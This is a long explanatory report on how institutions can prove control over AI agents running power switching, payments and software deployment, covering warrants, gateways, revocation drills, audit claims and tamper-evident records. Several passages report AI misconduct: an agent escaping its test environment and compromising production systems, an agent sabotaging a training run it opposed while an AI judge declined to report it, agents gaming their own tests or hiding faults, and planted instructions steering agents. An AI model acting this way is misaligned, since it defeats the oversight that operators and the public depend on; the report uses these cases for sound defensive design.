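# Verifiable Human Oversight of Autonomous Infrastructure: How an Institution Can Show That Delegated Authority Is Still Under Its Control

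## What delegated machine authority is, and why it needs proof

Delegated machine authority is the power an institution gives a software system to act in its name or on its assets. A bank delegates authority when it lets software block a customer's card, and a hospital does so when it lets software reorder drugs from a supplier. Services and equipment are autonomous infrastructure when software changes their state without a person approving each step.

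Protective relays have cut off faulty power lines for generations, using settings that an engineer chose beforehand. Agents are newer. They are software systems, usually built on an AI model, that choose their actions as well as carrying them out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary software by their ability to work from incomplete instructions, and from chatbots by their direct interaction with the world. An engineer who sets a relay to trip above a certain current knows exactly what she has authorised, but a manager who tells an agent to restore supply after a storm knows much less, because the agent works out the steps.

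Electricity companies already use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and deal with customers, as King reported in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of the research, describes a move from forecasting models towards agents that call engineering software and coordinate work over several steps. New York's Public Service Commission will require utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The regulators think the growing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure, as Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026).

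Reports of that kind depend on the records beneath them. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is one person's estimate, but it illustrates how an institution can have every legal right over a system and still have no evidence to show an examiner (the auditor, regulator, board or other outsider who judges the evidence).

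A system's abilities are easier to see than its permissions. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, separates capability (what a system is able to do) from authority (what it has a legitimate right to do). Professional norms help people keep the two apart, but software has no such norms, so it will act up to the limit of what it can do unless someone builds in a check. Bucci and Lu also separate advice from execution. A system that recommends a payment influences a decision, but it exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes the state of something. Such a change in the world outside the agent is called an effect.

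A warrant is the recorded grant under which an agent acts, including who gave it, to whom, for what, within which limits and until when. A gateway is the checkpoint an agent's request must pass before it can change equipment or data. Revocation is the withdrawal of a warrant before it expires.

### Bounds and revocation in three settings

A warrant is bounded if someone can state, before the agent starts, the most it could change. The warrant is revocable if the institution can stop all further effects within a known time. The practical requirements vary a lot with the kind of work.

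**Power switching.** *TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for checking grid agents' actions before they run, lists things an agent might do in a control room: query the energy management system, summarise alarms, work out a new division of output among power stations, or prepare a switching request. Most of that is advice, whereas opening a line changes the grid itself. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) gives an example of suitable bounds. It trains a language model to propose switching plans for the shutoffs that utilities use to lower wildfire risk. The plans may open lines but not close them, and a budget caps the number of switching operations. The model in that project assists human operators, but the same two limits would suit a warrant. They would have to sit in the gateway, out of the agent's reach, because an attacker can plant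 instructions in an equipment description or a note on an alarm. Revocation stops the next switching operation, but somebody still has to close the lines that are already open.

**Payments.** A limit on each payment achieves little without a daily limit, because an agent could pay out any amount in instalments. The warrant must also specify whose affairs the agent may act on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) discusses service agents that change bookings and issue refunds. The customer's request may be vague about price or refund conditions, and the customer may have no authority over the other travellers on the booking. Withdrawing the agent's warrant prevents further refunds, but a refund already issued or a non-refundable ticket already bought cannot simply be reversed and may require compensation.

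In software deployment, an agent's login to a code repository determines what it can change, but not whether its task covers security settings or the outside packages the program depends on. Review usually happens when someone merges the agent's work into the shared version. Shi and DiFranzo point out that this can be too late, because the agent's tests may already have called an outside service, or one of its commands may have exposed a password. Version control makes it easy to restore the old code, but it can't recall a public release that others have copied.

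So revoking authority prevents future actions but doesn't undo past ones, which is a separate job. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the harder an effect is to repair, the more evidence and independent review should come before it. Some institutions may also prefer a lease, which is a warrant that lapses after a short time unless they renew it.

### Control and oversight

Control is the ability to determine or stop what happens, while oversight is the ability to watch, judge and correct it. People often use the two words interchangeably, in regulation and conversation. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) tries to distinguish them. According to the paper, control aims to prevent failures and is applied before or during operation, through technical and operational means such as programmed limits or a person who can halt the process. Oversight is either a review of what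 has happened or a policy and management function, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid future ones. The distinction comes from research on company boards, where one older definition of control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

In a payment system, a gateway that blocks any transfer above a set sum is a means of control, while a clerk who compares yesterday's transfers with yesterday's invoices provides oversight. Reviewing transfers afterward can be enough where errors are easy to fix; banks sometimes catch fraud in time to reverse the transaction. But an alarm that summons an engineer prevents nothing unless the engineer can intervene, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always needs control.

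Control and oversight each depend on conditions that may not hold. Control needs either limits set in advance or a person able to judge on the spot, and it breaks down when circumstances change in ways the limits were not designed for. Oversight requires, above all, the ability to detect failures. Live oversight can be impossible when a system acts too fast or when people don't understand what it is doing. Nobody can watch a fuel injector cycle by cycle, so engineers rely on designed limits. When a language model changes the code of a complex system, tests can check the change, but a person watching often can't tell what the change will do, and frequently the system's developers can't either.

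Whether an arrangement counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A production line with a human inspector at the end can be seen as an automated process under oversight or as a larger system with control built in. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided management states it and explains how the arrangement meets its purpose.

Many institutions would offer only a policy that names a human overseer. Such a policy is not evidence of control or oversight, because it doesn't show whether the overseer can stop an action before it takes effect or would recognise a bad one. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's job is to approve the computer's decisions, and the designers made no provision for that person to decide otherwise. Manheim and Homewood also propose a form for documenting any method of supervision, with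 seven entries: its name, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, the human involvement, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. A policy that names an overseer covers only the human involvement and perhaps the method's name.

Manheim and Homewood also suggest a rough measure of oversight, coverage times detection times remediation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer sees 50% of an agent's bad actions, recognises 60% of those she sees, and corrects 80% of those she recognises. Then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so she corrects about a quarter of the bad actions. An institution can't establish any of these three rates by giving her name and job title. It can measure the second with seeded tests, which place known bad requests among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. Manheim and Homewood reviewed literature and tested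 no deployed system, so their evidence doesn't show how often a named overseer is only a formality.

### Answering to someone

An institution could have good control and oversight without showing either to anyone else, but accountability involves other people. Shi and DiFranzo use a definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor is accountable when it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it, and require correction or some other consequence. A log may be evidence before such a forum, but it does not make anyone accountable if nobody can question it or demand anything based on it.

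Different audiences need different things from the same record. An auditor needs to know which version of a policy applied and what the agent's credentials allowed. A traveller whose seat an agent cancelled at somebody else's request needs less detail, but she should be able to learn what happened, on whose claimed authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Without an identifier for the action, she can't find the right complaints desk. Warrant visibility means that people entitled to know can see which warrant covered an action and which warrants are live now. It does not require opening every log to everyone, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that full traces can expose customers' data and turn into surveillance of staff.

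An AI agent can't answer for its actions because, as Chan and colleagues note, it is not a legal entity. They propose linking an agent's actions to a person or company, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. The link need not be public, since an authorised party could look it up when a dispute arises.

When an institution delegates a decision to a machine, the person who answers for the action is not the agent that selected it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that this removes a safeguard institutions are used to having. An institution that gives authority to an employee relies on more than her good character. She knows before she acts that she could lose her job, her professional standing or, in extreme cases, her liberty if she misuses that authority. An agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain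 it, take away its tools or shut it down, but these are repairs to a component, and the prospect of them gives the agent no personal stake in the decision. DeBardeleben's example is an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. Loosening a numerical tolerance would let the run finish but would also hide the fault. A scientist who took that shortcut would have reason to expect trouble later, but the agent would not.

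DeBardeleben allows that penalties might work on future systems that care about their own continuation, but a system with strong reasons to preserve itself might also resist shutdown or conceal its defects. A more serious objection is that the law holds the makers and operators of autopilots and medical devices responsible, not the devices themselves, and perhaps that is enough here. He thinks this is partly right, because liability gives a company a reason to take care. But liability affects the agent only through what the company builds, and if the company builds no controls that work before the agent acts, liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

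His argument supports the conclusion that agents lack one of the usual grounds for trusting a delegate, which is fear of consequences. The institution therefore has to put something else in its place, and outsiders who are asked to rely on that substitute will want to check it. The argument does not imply that agents behave worse than people. He does not measure how far fear of consequences keeps human staff in line, and he concedes that the pressure is often weak.

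In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent escaped its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had set the objective and built the containment that failed, but no one directed each step. Hugging Face later reconstructed a detailed record of roughly 17,600 actions over several days, but too late to stop any of them.

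### What outsiders can see at present

Shi and DiFranzo studied how many of the mechanisms used for accountability are visible from outside. They examined 63 public documents from 2020 onward: 46 research papers and 17 other items, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They deliberately chose detailed documents. Each had to describe a system that does more than produce a single reply, show at least one mechanism that mediates between the model and the world, and contain enough information to classify at least two functions. A wider search returned 917 distinct records, of which they read 15 promising candidates and added none to the sample.

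One coder then judged how clearly each document showed each function. The coder marked a function "present" only with explicit evidence, and "partial" when the document described a mechanism but left its role vague, such as mentioning human review without specifying when it happens.

| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (the tools and systems through which the agent acts) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
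| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

Only one document had a clear route for challenge, and it was a general framework for designing contestable AI that did not concern a running agent. Independent validation was rare because most documents that mentioned a checker did not indicate what separated it from the agent. Simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic, cited by DeBardeleben, illustrate why that separation matters. An agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the trace declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

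Some of the lead for tool mediation in these counts comes from the entry rule, which favoured documents that describe tools. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, so Shi and DiFranzo looked at the 17 other items separately and found a similar pattern. Tool mediation was clearly present in 11 of them and traces in 9, while checkpoints, independent validation and challenge were present in 1 each and recovery in none. The line between "present" and "partial" is a bigger concern, because no second coder tested where it fell and combining the two categories makes the gap much smaller, with 55 items for tool mediation and 46 for checkpoints. The finding is best read as showing that public documents often mention stopping and repair but seldom explain them well enough for a reader to follow.

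The audit also covers only what is public. A company may have excellent checkpoints that it has never described, and a checkpoint that looks good in the documentation may not work. Shi and DiFranzo make no claims about either case. Even so, an examiner will tend to find published material that explains what an agent can do, and will need the institution to produce the rest.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

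If the institution produces the evidence, the examiner needs some assurance that it comes from the right source and that nobody has altered it since. Two cryptographic tools provide most of that assurance.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two files with the same hash is out of practical reach, as is working back from a hash to an unknown file. (The second protection fails if there are few possibilities. Anyone who knows that a file contains either "approved" or "refused" can hash both words and compare.)

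A hash alone doesn't protect a record, because a person who can rewrite the file can also recompute the hash. It becomes useful once a copy of the hash is stored where that person can't change it. An institution can publish the hash of today's records, or deposit it with an outsider, while keeping the records private. This is an evidence commitment, a short cryptographic value that is published or deposited early and exposes any later change to the record.

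A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can share with anyone. To sign a document, the owner's computer hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches this exact document. If a signed warrant lets an agent open three lines and someone changes the three to an eight, the check fails, and it should be infeasible to make a new signature that passes without the private key.

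An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party or device that a stated fact holds. The signature shows which key signed the statement, but not whether the statement is true or who used the key. A faulty sensor can sign a wrong reading, and a thief's signature with a stolen key looks the same as the owner's. Cryptographic methods can also become insecure over time. Researchers have broken older hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-1, so records that have to last for decades need a way to move to newer methods.

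### A fictional electricity distributor

The worked calculations use a fictional electricity distributor with invented figures. The company runs 20 agents, which between them switch lines, make payments and deploy software. The agents send their requests through 8 gateways and carry out 2,000 state-changing actions on an ordinary day, 60 of which need a person's approval first.

That is an average of 100 actions per agent and 250 per gateway, or one action every 43 seconds around the clock. If a member of staff spent two minutes on each, checking all 2,000 would take almost 67 hours of work a day, or more than eight full shifts. At the same rate, the 60 approvals take two hours. The fictional company has therefore assigned its staff to the 3% of actions where it thinks they matter most.

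No one reviews the other 1,940 before they take effect. For those, the fictional company depends on correct warrants and on complete mediation, the condition that effects can occur only through a gateway. If one agent still has an old password that opens the payment system directly, the company's records will not show what that agent did with it, even if the other safeguards work perfectly.

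## Turning "we are in control" into claims that can be tested

A director of the fictional electricity company might tell a regulator that the company is in control of its agents. The regulator can't test that claim because it doesn't specify which agents, over what period, by what standard or according to whose records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when people settle four things before they look at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The method comes from professional auditing, where auditors ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job.

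Zhao's teaching example is an invented firm that uses an agent to email documents and states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version claims only that each email the agent sent to an outside address with an attachment in March complied with version 3 of a particular policy, which requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand. This claim is narrower, but an auditor can use three sets of records to determine whether it is true: the agent's log, the approvals held on a separate authorisation server, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

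For one email, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the authorisation server held no approval. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the claim for the whole month. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed, and the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao allows the verdict "supported" only with evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied.

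### Five claims for the fictional company

"We are in control" contains at least five claims, and any one of them could be false while the others were true. The table lists them for the fictional company over a 90-day quarter, and all the figures are invented. In that quarter, the company's agents carry out about 180,000 actions, 5,400 of which require a person's approval.

| Claim | Pass condition | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
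|---|---|---|---|
| **Warrant claim:** every action fell within a live warrant | 0 exceptions in about 180,000 actions | A match between every action and a warrant in force at that moment | One action with no live warrant, or outside its warrant's limits |
| **Record claim:** the record is complete and unaltered | 0 unexplained differences from outside records; 50 of 50 deliberately withheld entries found; every evidence commitment matches | Comparison of the gateway logs with records from the bank, the switching equipment and the code repository | One effect with no entry, one withheld entry missed, or one commitment that doesn't match |
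| **Revocation claim:** the company can withdraw authority within a stated time, after which nothing takes effect | 60 seconds or less in 20 of 20 unannounced drills, one per agent, with 0 later effects | Timed drills, checked against bank and equipment records | One effect under a withdrawn warrant after the 60 seconds |
| **Human-decision claim:** named people decide the reserved matters and catch errors at a stated rate | A named person's prior decision for all 5,400 reserved actions; at least 90 of 100 seeded tests caught | Signed decisions tied to the exact action; seeded-test results | One reserved action with no prior decision, or 11 seeded tests missed |
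| **Fallback claim:** the service can run without the agents for a stated period | One 72-hour drill with all 20 agents shut off, all essential switching done and no urgent payment over 24 hours late | Records of the drill, including proof that the agents were off | One essential job missed, or staff turning an agent back on early |

The zeros are strict because a single exception makes a claim about every action false. An institution that prefers to tolerate a few exceptions should put the number in the claim before the quarter starts. Sampling can't show that there were no exceptions. An examiner who checks 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, but that could still mean almost 1,800 bad actions out of 180,000. The fictional company therefore has a computer match every action to its warrant.

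The warrant needs a cap on how fast money can leave as well as the 60-second limit, because a faulty payment agent could send hundreds of requests in a minute. Each agent acts about once every 864 seconds on average, and at that rate a 60-second delay would let through one action in about 14 withdrawals of authority. The fallback claim depends on what counts as "essential". Staff don't have the hours to take over all the agents' work, so the company has to list in advance what it would drop.

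A complete record also needs enough detail in each entry for someone to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the counterexample of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

Engineers in dangerous industries have a standard way to present such claims, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the field's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Its basic parts are a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. Engineers often diagram a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main goal at the top, smaller goals beneath it, and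 test results or data at the bottom.

People tend to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Suppose the fictional company completes each of its 20 revocation drills in under 60 seconds. The drills support the revocation claim only if every effect passes through one of the 8 gateways, each gateway checks that a warrant is still live before allowing a request, and conditions during the drills resembled those of a real emergency. If an agent could bypass the gateways with an old password to the payment system, the drills would not support the claim, even if every recorded time was accurate. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published AI safety framework, which placed evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

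*Assurance 2.0* (2020) aims to counter confirmation bias by having the people who write a safety case search for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence, and record how they dealt with each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to the claim that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", which can be tested because it sets a time limit. The team has to refute each doubt, mitigate it, or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt. The method leaves practitioners to decide how much evidence is enough, according to the risk. For the fictional company's revocation claim, an obvious defeater is a gateway that has lost its network connection and never receives the revocation.

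A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this when they base a case mainly on tests run at release. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout design, not only because test flights succeeded. Feakins and colleagues think a case should start with a hazard analysis during development and continue until the system is retired. An identified owner has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further. The fictional company would at least have to reopen its case whenever a supplier replaces the model behind an agent.

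### Why "nothing else happened" is hard to prove

A log entry and a matching bank statement are good evidence that a payment happened, but showing that no other payment happened is much harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same difficulty for governments, which can prove they have a capability by demonstrating it but may need a lot of evidence of several kinds to prove they lack one.

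Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't establish that all its operations were authorized. In one case, an agent opens two lines under valid warrants and logs both. In a second case, it also opens a third line without a warrant and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, which leaves "undecidable". Signing or hashing the log doesn't help, because the third operation was never recorded.

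*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a harness, the program that runs an agent, passes its commands to tools and writes the record. The researchers gave the harness a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, and then made it falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain still verified in all 28. Careful reading didn't help much either. One AI reader noticed 49% of altered records while wrongly suspecting 5% of clean ones; another noticed 85% but suspected 42% of the clean ones. When the researchers compared the harness's record with a ledger kept outside the harness and checked each against the other, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The ledger was inside their test environment, though, so nobody was trying to corrupt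 it.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which inspectors cope with negative claims, and all three would work for the fictional company. It can declare every agent, gateway and password, which gives an examiner a finite list to check. The examiner can then look for anything missing from the list. Where a quantity is limited and known, accounting for all of it leaves little room for anything hidden. For example, the change in a bank balance has to equal receipts minus the payments on record. Circuit breakers often count their operations, and those counts should equal the recorded switching by agents and staff combined. No similar total exists for files an agent has read or copied, so the record claim will be weaker there.

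Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, checks for missing records with a ratio, C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number that have a validated record. If the bank's statement shows that the fictional company's agents made 500 payments and the company has records of 495, C is 0.99. If the company counted N from its own log instead, it would get a perfect score of 495 out of 495. Brömme adds that even a perfect score with N counted from an independent source doesn't prove that nothing happened outside the system.

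It is sometimes possible to estimate how many actions every log missed. Biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next, and Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies the idea to agents. One "catch" is the actions in the activity logs, and the other is the actions visible in the final state of the system. If the two miss actions independently, then

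actions missed by both = (logs only × final state only) / found in both.

Suppose that on one bad day the fictional company finds 1,140 actions in both sources, 760 only in the logs and 60 only in the final state. The estimated number of actions missing from both sources is 760 × 60 / 1,140 = 40, which brings the day's estimated total to 2,000.

Theodoro tested the method on a working system by repeatedly killing and restarting the programs that carried the logs. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs excluded for technical faults are counted as failures. Without the final-state record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had hit both activity logs. The estimate can also be wrong without any visible sign. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace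 in the final state, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider. Nobody tampered with the logs in the live test, so the method is best suited to accidental losses.

### Whom the evidence has to withstand

Evidence that would expose an accident may be useless against a person who is hiding something. For each claim, the company and the examiner therefore need to agree on the worst behaviour the evidence should be able to expose.

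Even honest mistakes, the mildest case, are enough to leave a single log incomplete. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies without recording either the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and every record looked orderly. Logs are also most likely to lose entries when a system is under stress, according to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). If a checkpoint allows an action and then loses the record of its answer, the action goes ahead with no evidence. Comparing the log with a second record will usually reveal such gaps, but someone has to show that the comparison detects losses, which is why the fictional company's record claim includes 50 withheld entries.

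A compromised agent is one that an attacker has taken over or misled, for instance with instructions hidden in a document. Nothing the agent produces about itself is reliable, including its log, explanations and test results. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a patch and then writes tests that the patch passes. Passing those tests is evidence about the behavior they exercise, but it doesn't necessarily show that the original weakness is gone. A human approval can also be unreliable if the agent showed the approver a misleading summary, so the approval has to be tied to the exact line, amount or file. Gateway records remain reliable when an agent is compromised, as long as the agent can't alter them or bypass the gateway.

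The gateway records also fail if the dishonest party is the operator, meaning the company itself or managers who command its systems. In Zhao's example, a separate team runs the mail gateway, which protects well against the agent and the agent's team but much less against a director who can give orders to both teams. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt with its own key and post it to a public log. This works unless every such service colludes with the operator. It would work well for the fictional company's payments, because the bank is a separate firm, but would do little for switching, because the company owns the switches and a signed reading from its own equipment is still only the company's claim. The operator of the upstream high-voltage grid might see the load change, but probably not which line opened.

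Some dishonest operators will cheat only if they think they won't be caught. Harack and colleagues call such an operator a "covert adversary". Surprise drills can deter these operators without catching every violation.

The hardest case is a compromised record-keeper. Zhao's proofs and the test by Dai and colleagues both assume that the second record is accurate, so neither can be relied on if an attacker controls that record. Theodoro's estimate fails too, because its interval never contained the true count when 5% of the lines in all three logs were forged. An early evidence commitment protects records written before the attack, but not later ones. To protect later records, the company needs several record-keepers with different owners and administrators. Brömme points out that an AI system that audits the records can also be attacked, so its findings need checking as well.

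Stronger evidence is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that develop advanced AI. At the lowest, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them and can spot glaring gaps. The second catches negligence but assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. The third catches most concealment, but not a compromised monitoring system, and the fourth is meant to expose deliberate deception by well-resourced actors. Rough cost estimates range from $300,000 for a short engagement to several million dollars a year. An electricity distributor doesn't need the same level for everything. It could reasonably demand evidence that holds up against a dishonest operator for payments, where insiders stand to gain, and accept evidence that holds up only against mistakes and compromised agents for routine software updates.

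### Deciding what to delegate

An institution can make all five claims easier to meet by choosing carefully what it delegates. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) suggest approving in advance a region of permitted actions, which they call a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks a person at its edge. Outside the envelope, it either refers the matter to someone with authority or doesn't act.

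An action lies inside the envelope if it satisfies four conditions, or predicates:

- Semantic: this is the task that was meant.
- Evidentiary: the information behind it is admissible and up to date.
- Procedural: the method is an approved one.
- Institutional: the agent has authority for it under the institution's rules.

One example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It must identify the right traveller and meeting, use airline data less than 15 minutes old, and follow a set procedure that includes releasing any held fare if the request for approval fails. It may act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin, with a fare increase of no more than 200. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a message. It asks first if the increase is close to the cap, and it may not change an international trip without approval.

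The envelope needs rules for sequences of actions as well as for single actions, because steps that are allowed separately may be forbidden together. For example, an institution may allow someone to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment.

Software can check a fare against a cap exactly, but it often has to infer the rest, such as which meeting an employee had in mind. Armesto and Kolb accept that many envelopes will be probabilistic. An agent may then carry out an action *a* only if

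P(all four predicates hold) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Suppose the fictional company's agent is 99% sure of each predicate. The chance that all four hold is then somewhere between 96% and 99%, depending on whether the errors tend to occur together. That would clear a 95% threshold for reordering office supplies, but not a 99.9% threshold for opening a line that feeds a hospital.

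An envelope with an uncertain edge is arguably a weak limit. If 2,000 actions a day all just cleared a 95% threshold, about 100 of them would break at least one condition, and the fictional company would fail its warrant claim every day. The probabilities may also be wrong, particularly if they come from the model proposing the action. The measures Armesto and Kolb propose for this problem include the false-autonomy rate, which is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carries out without asking, and the over-escalation rate, which is the share of cases it refers to a person needlessly. Both are necessary because an agent that asked about everything would have a false-autonomy rate of zero but be useless.

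They also propose testing whether the envelope changes when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. Suppose the original wording permits 100 actions, and a paraphrase permits 90 of those and 10 others. Of the 110 actions permitted under at least one wording, 20 are permitted under only one, so the stability is 1 − 20/110, or about 0.82. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows what scores are achievable. Both authors are executives at a company that develops software along these lines.

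These measures show how uncertain the edge is but don't reduce the uncertainty. Using two sets of limits answers the objection better. The warrant's outer limits should be things a gateway can check exactly, such as a list of lines, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The zero in the warrant claim applies to these outer limits. Inferred predicates can then narrow what the agent does within them, and the company reports the predicates' error rate separately. An agent that misunderstands a request can still do the wrong thing, but it can't exceed the outer limits.

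The company also has to know how good the agent is before anyone corrects its work. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) calculates what happens when an agent is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The finished work is right 90% of the time, so a manager who looks only at finished work will think the agent is 35% more competent than it is, and may give it more authority because of the reviewers' corrections. Azevedo also calculates how much review is needed to reach a target accuracy. If an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, and the target is 80%, people must review at least (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of its output.

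These results come from a mathematical model, but the arithmetic matters for the fictional company, which reviews only 3% of actions. If its agents are right 99% of the time, they make 20 mistakes a day. Reviewing a random 3% of actions and catching 90% of the mistakes there would remove about one mistake every two days. The company chooses its 60 approvals by risk, which should catch more than a random sample would, but customers still experience the agents' own error rate on everything else. The company should let agents act without approval only on the kinds of work where it could accept that rate.

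## Writing warrants and making them visible

The fictional company can check its warrant claim by computer only if it writes its warrants in a form that software can compare with a request. "Restore supply after the storm" is a reasonable instruction to an engineer, but a gateway can't use it to determine whether an agent may open line 17.

### The fields of a warrant

Authors use different names for much the same document. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, calls it a "mandate", after the contract in Italian civil law by which one person acts for another. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, calls it a "delegation receipt", while *Authenticated Delegation for AI Agents* uses "delegation credential". Security engineers have long used "capability token" for a piece of data that carries a permission, and Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens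 for Agentic Delegation Chains*, follows that tradition.

A full warrant has eight fields: the issuer, the holder, the permitted actions, the limits on their arguments, the purpose, the expiry time, any right to delegate further, and a link to the parent warrant if there is one.

The issuer grants the authority, and the holder is the agent that receives it. Niyikiza identifies the holder by a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. Niyikiza leaves each institution to record who controls which key, so an examiner needs that record as well as the warrants. Racioppi ties the issuer to a verified identity, such as an organisation's electronic seal, and includes the agent's model and version in the holder field, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's key.

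A warrant lists the tools, or functions, that the agent may call, and any tool not on the list is forbidden. Arguments are the values the agent supplies with a call, such as which line to open and for how many minutes. Niyikiza defines nine kinds of limit on arguments, including an exact value, a numerical range and a list of allowed values. If a warrant limits any of a tool's arguments, the gateway must refuse a call to that tool that leaves out a limited argument or includes one the warrant doesn't mention. An agent therefore can't add an extra argument to override a safety lock.

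Racioppi also attaches a quota and an oversight class to each permitted action. The quota caps a total, such as the sum of all payments made while the mandate lasts. The oversight class determines whether the action runs automatically, waits for a person to confirm it, or never runs. The signed mandate therefore records who decided that a kind of action could run unattended.

Purpose is the field that software can use least. Niyikiza's format has no such field, and Nelson bans ordinary language from the part of the receipt that sets out permissions. Racioppi includes a declared purpose and copies it into every log record. A gateway can't determine whether opening a line serves the purpose "repairs after the March storm", but an examiner who finds that purpose on an action in May will know to ask whether the action was part of those repairs.

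Warrants should expire quickly. Niyikiza suggests a maximum of 90 days for any warrant but recommends much less in practice, with the last warrant in a chain lasting about as long as a single action.

### Attenuation

Agents often split a job and hand the parts to other agents, so the remaining two fields cover delegation. One sets how many times holders may pass authority on, and the other identifies the warrant from which a new one derives. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, consider a complete ban on delegation a failure too, because agents that can't pass on part of their authority end up sharing credentials that carry all of it.

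The better rule is attenuation: a derived warrant can never be wider than its parent. If C(W) is the set of all calls, each a tool with particular arguments, that warrant W permits, then

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

The rule holds at every step, so the last warrant in a chain can't permit anything the first, or root, warrant didn't. OAuth, the standard many websites use to let one application act on another's behalf, doesn't provide this by itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out that OAuth's existing delegation field records who acted at each step but not the limits that applied.

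Niyikiza proposes six conditions, or invariants, that every derived warrant must meet:

- **Authority.** The holder of the parent warrant signed the child.
- **Depth.** The child is exactly one step further from the root, and within the maximum number of steps. A child may lower that maximum but not raise it.
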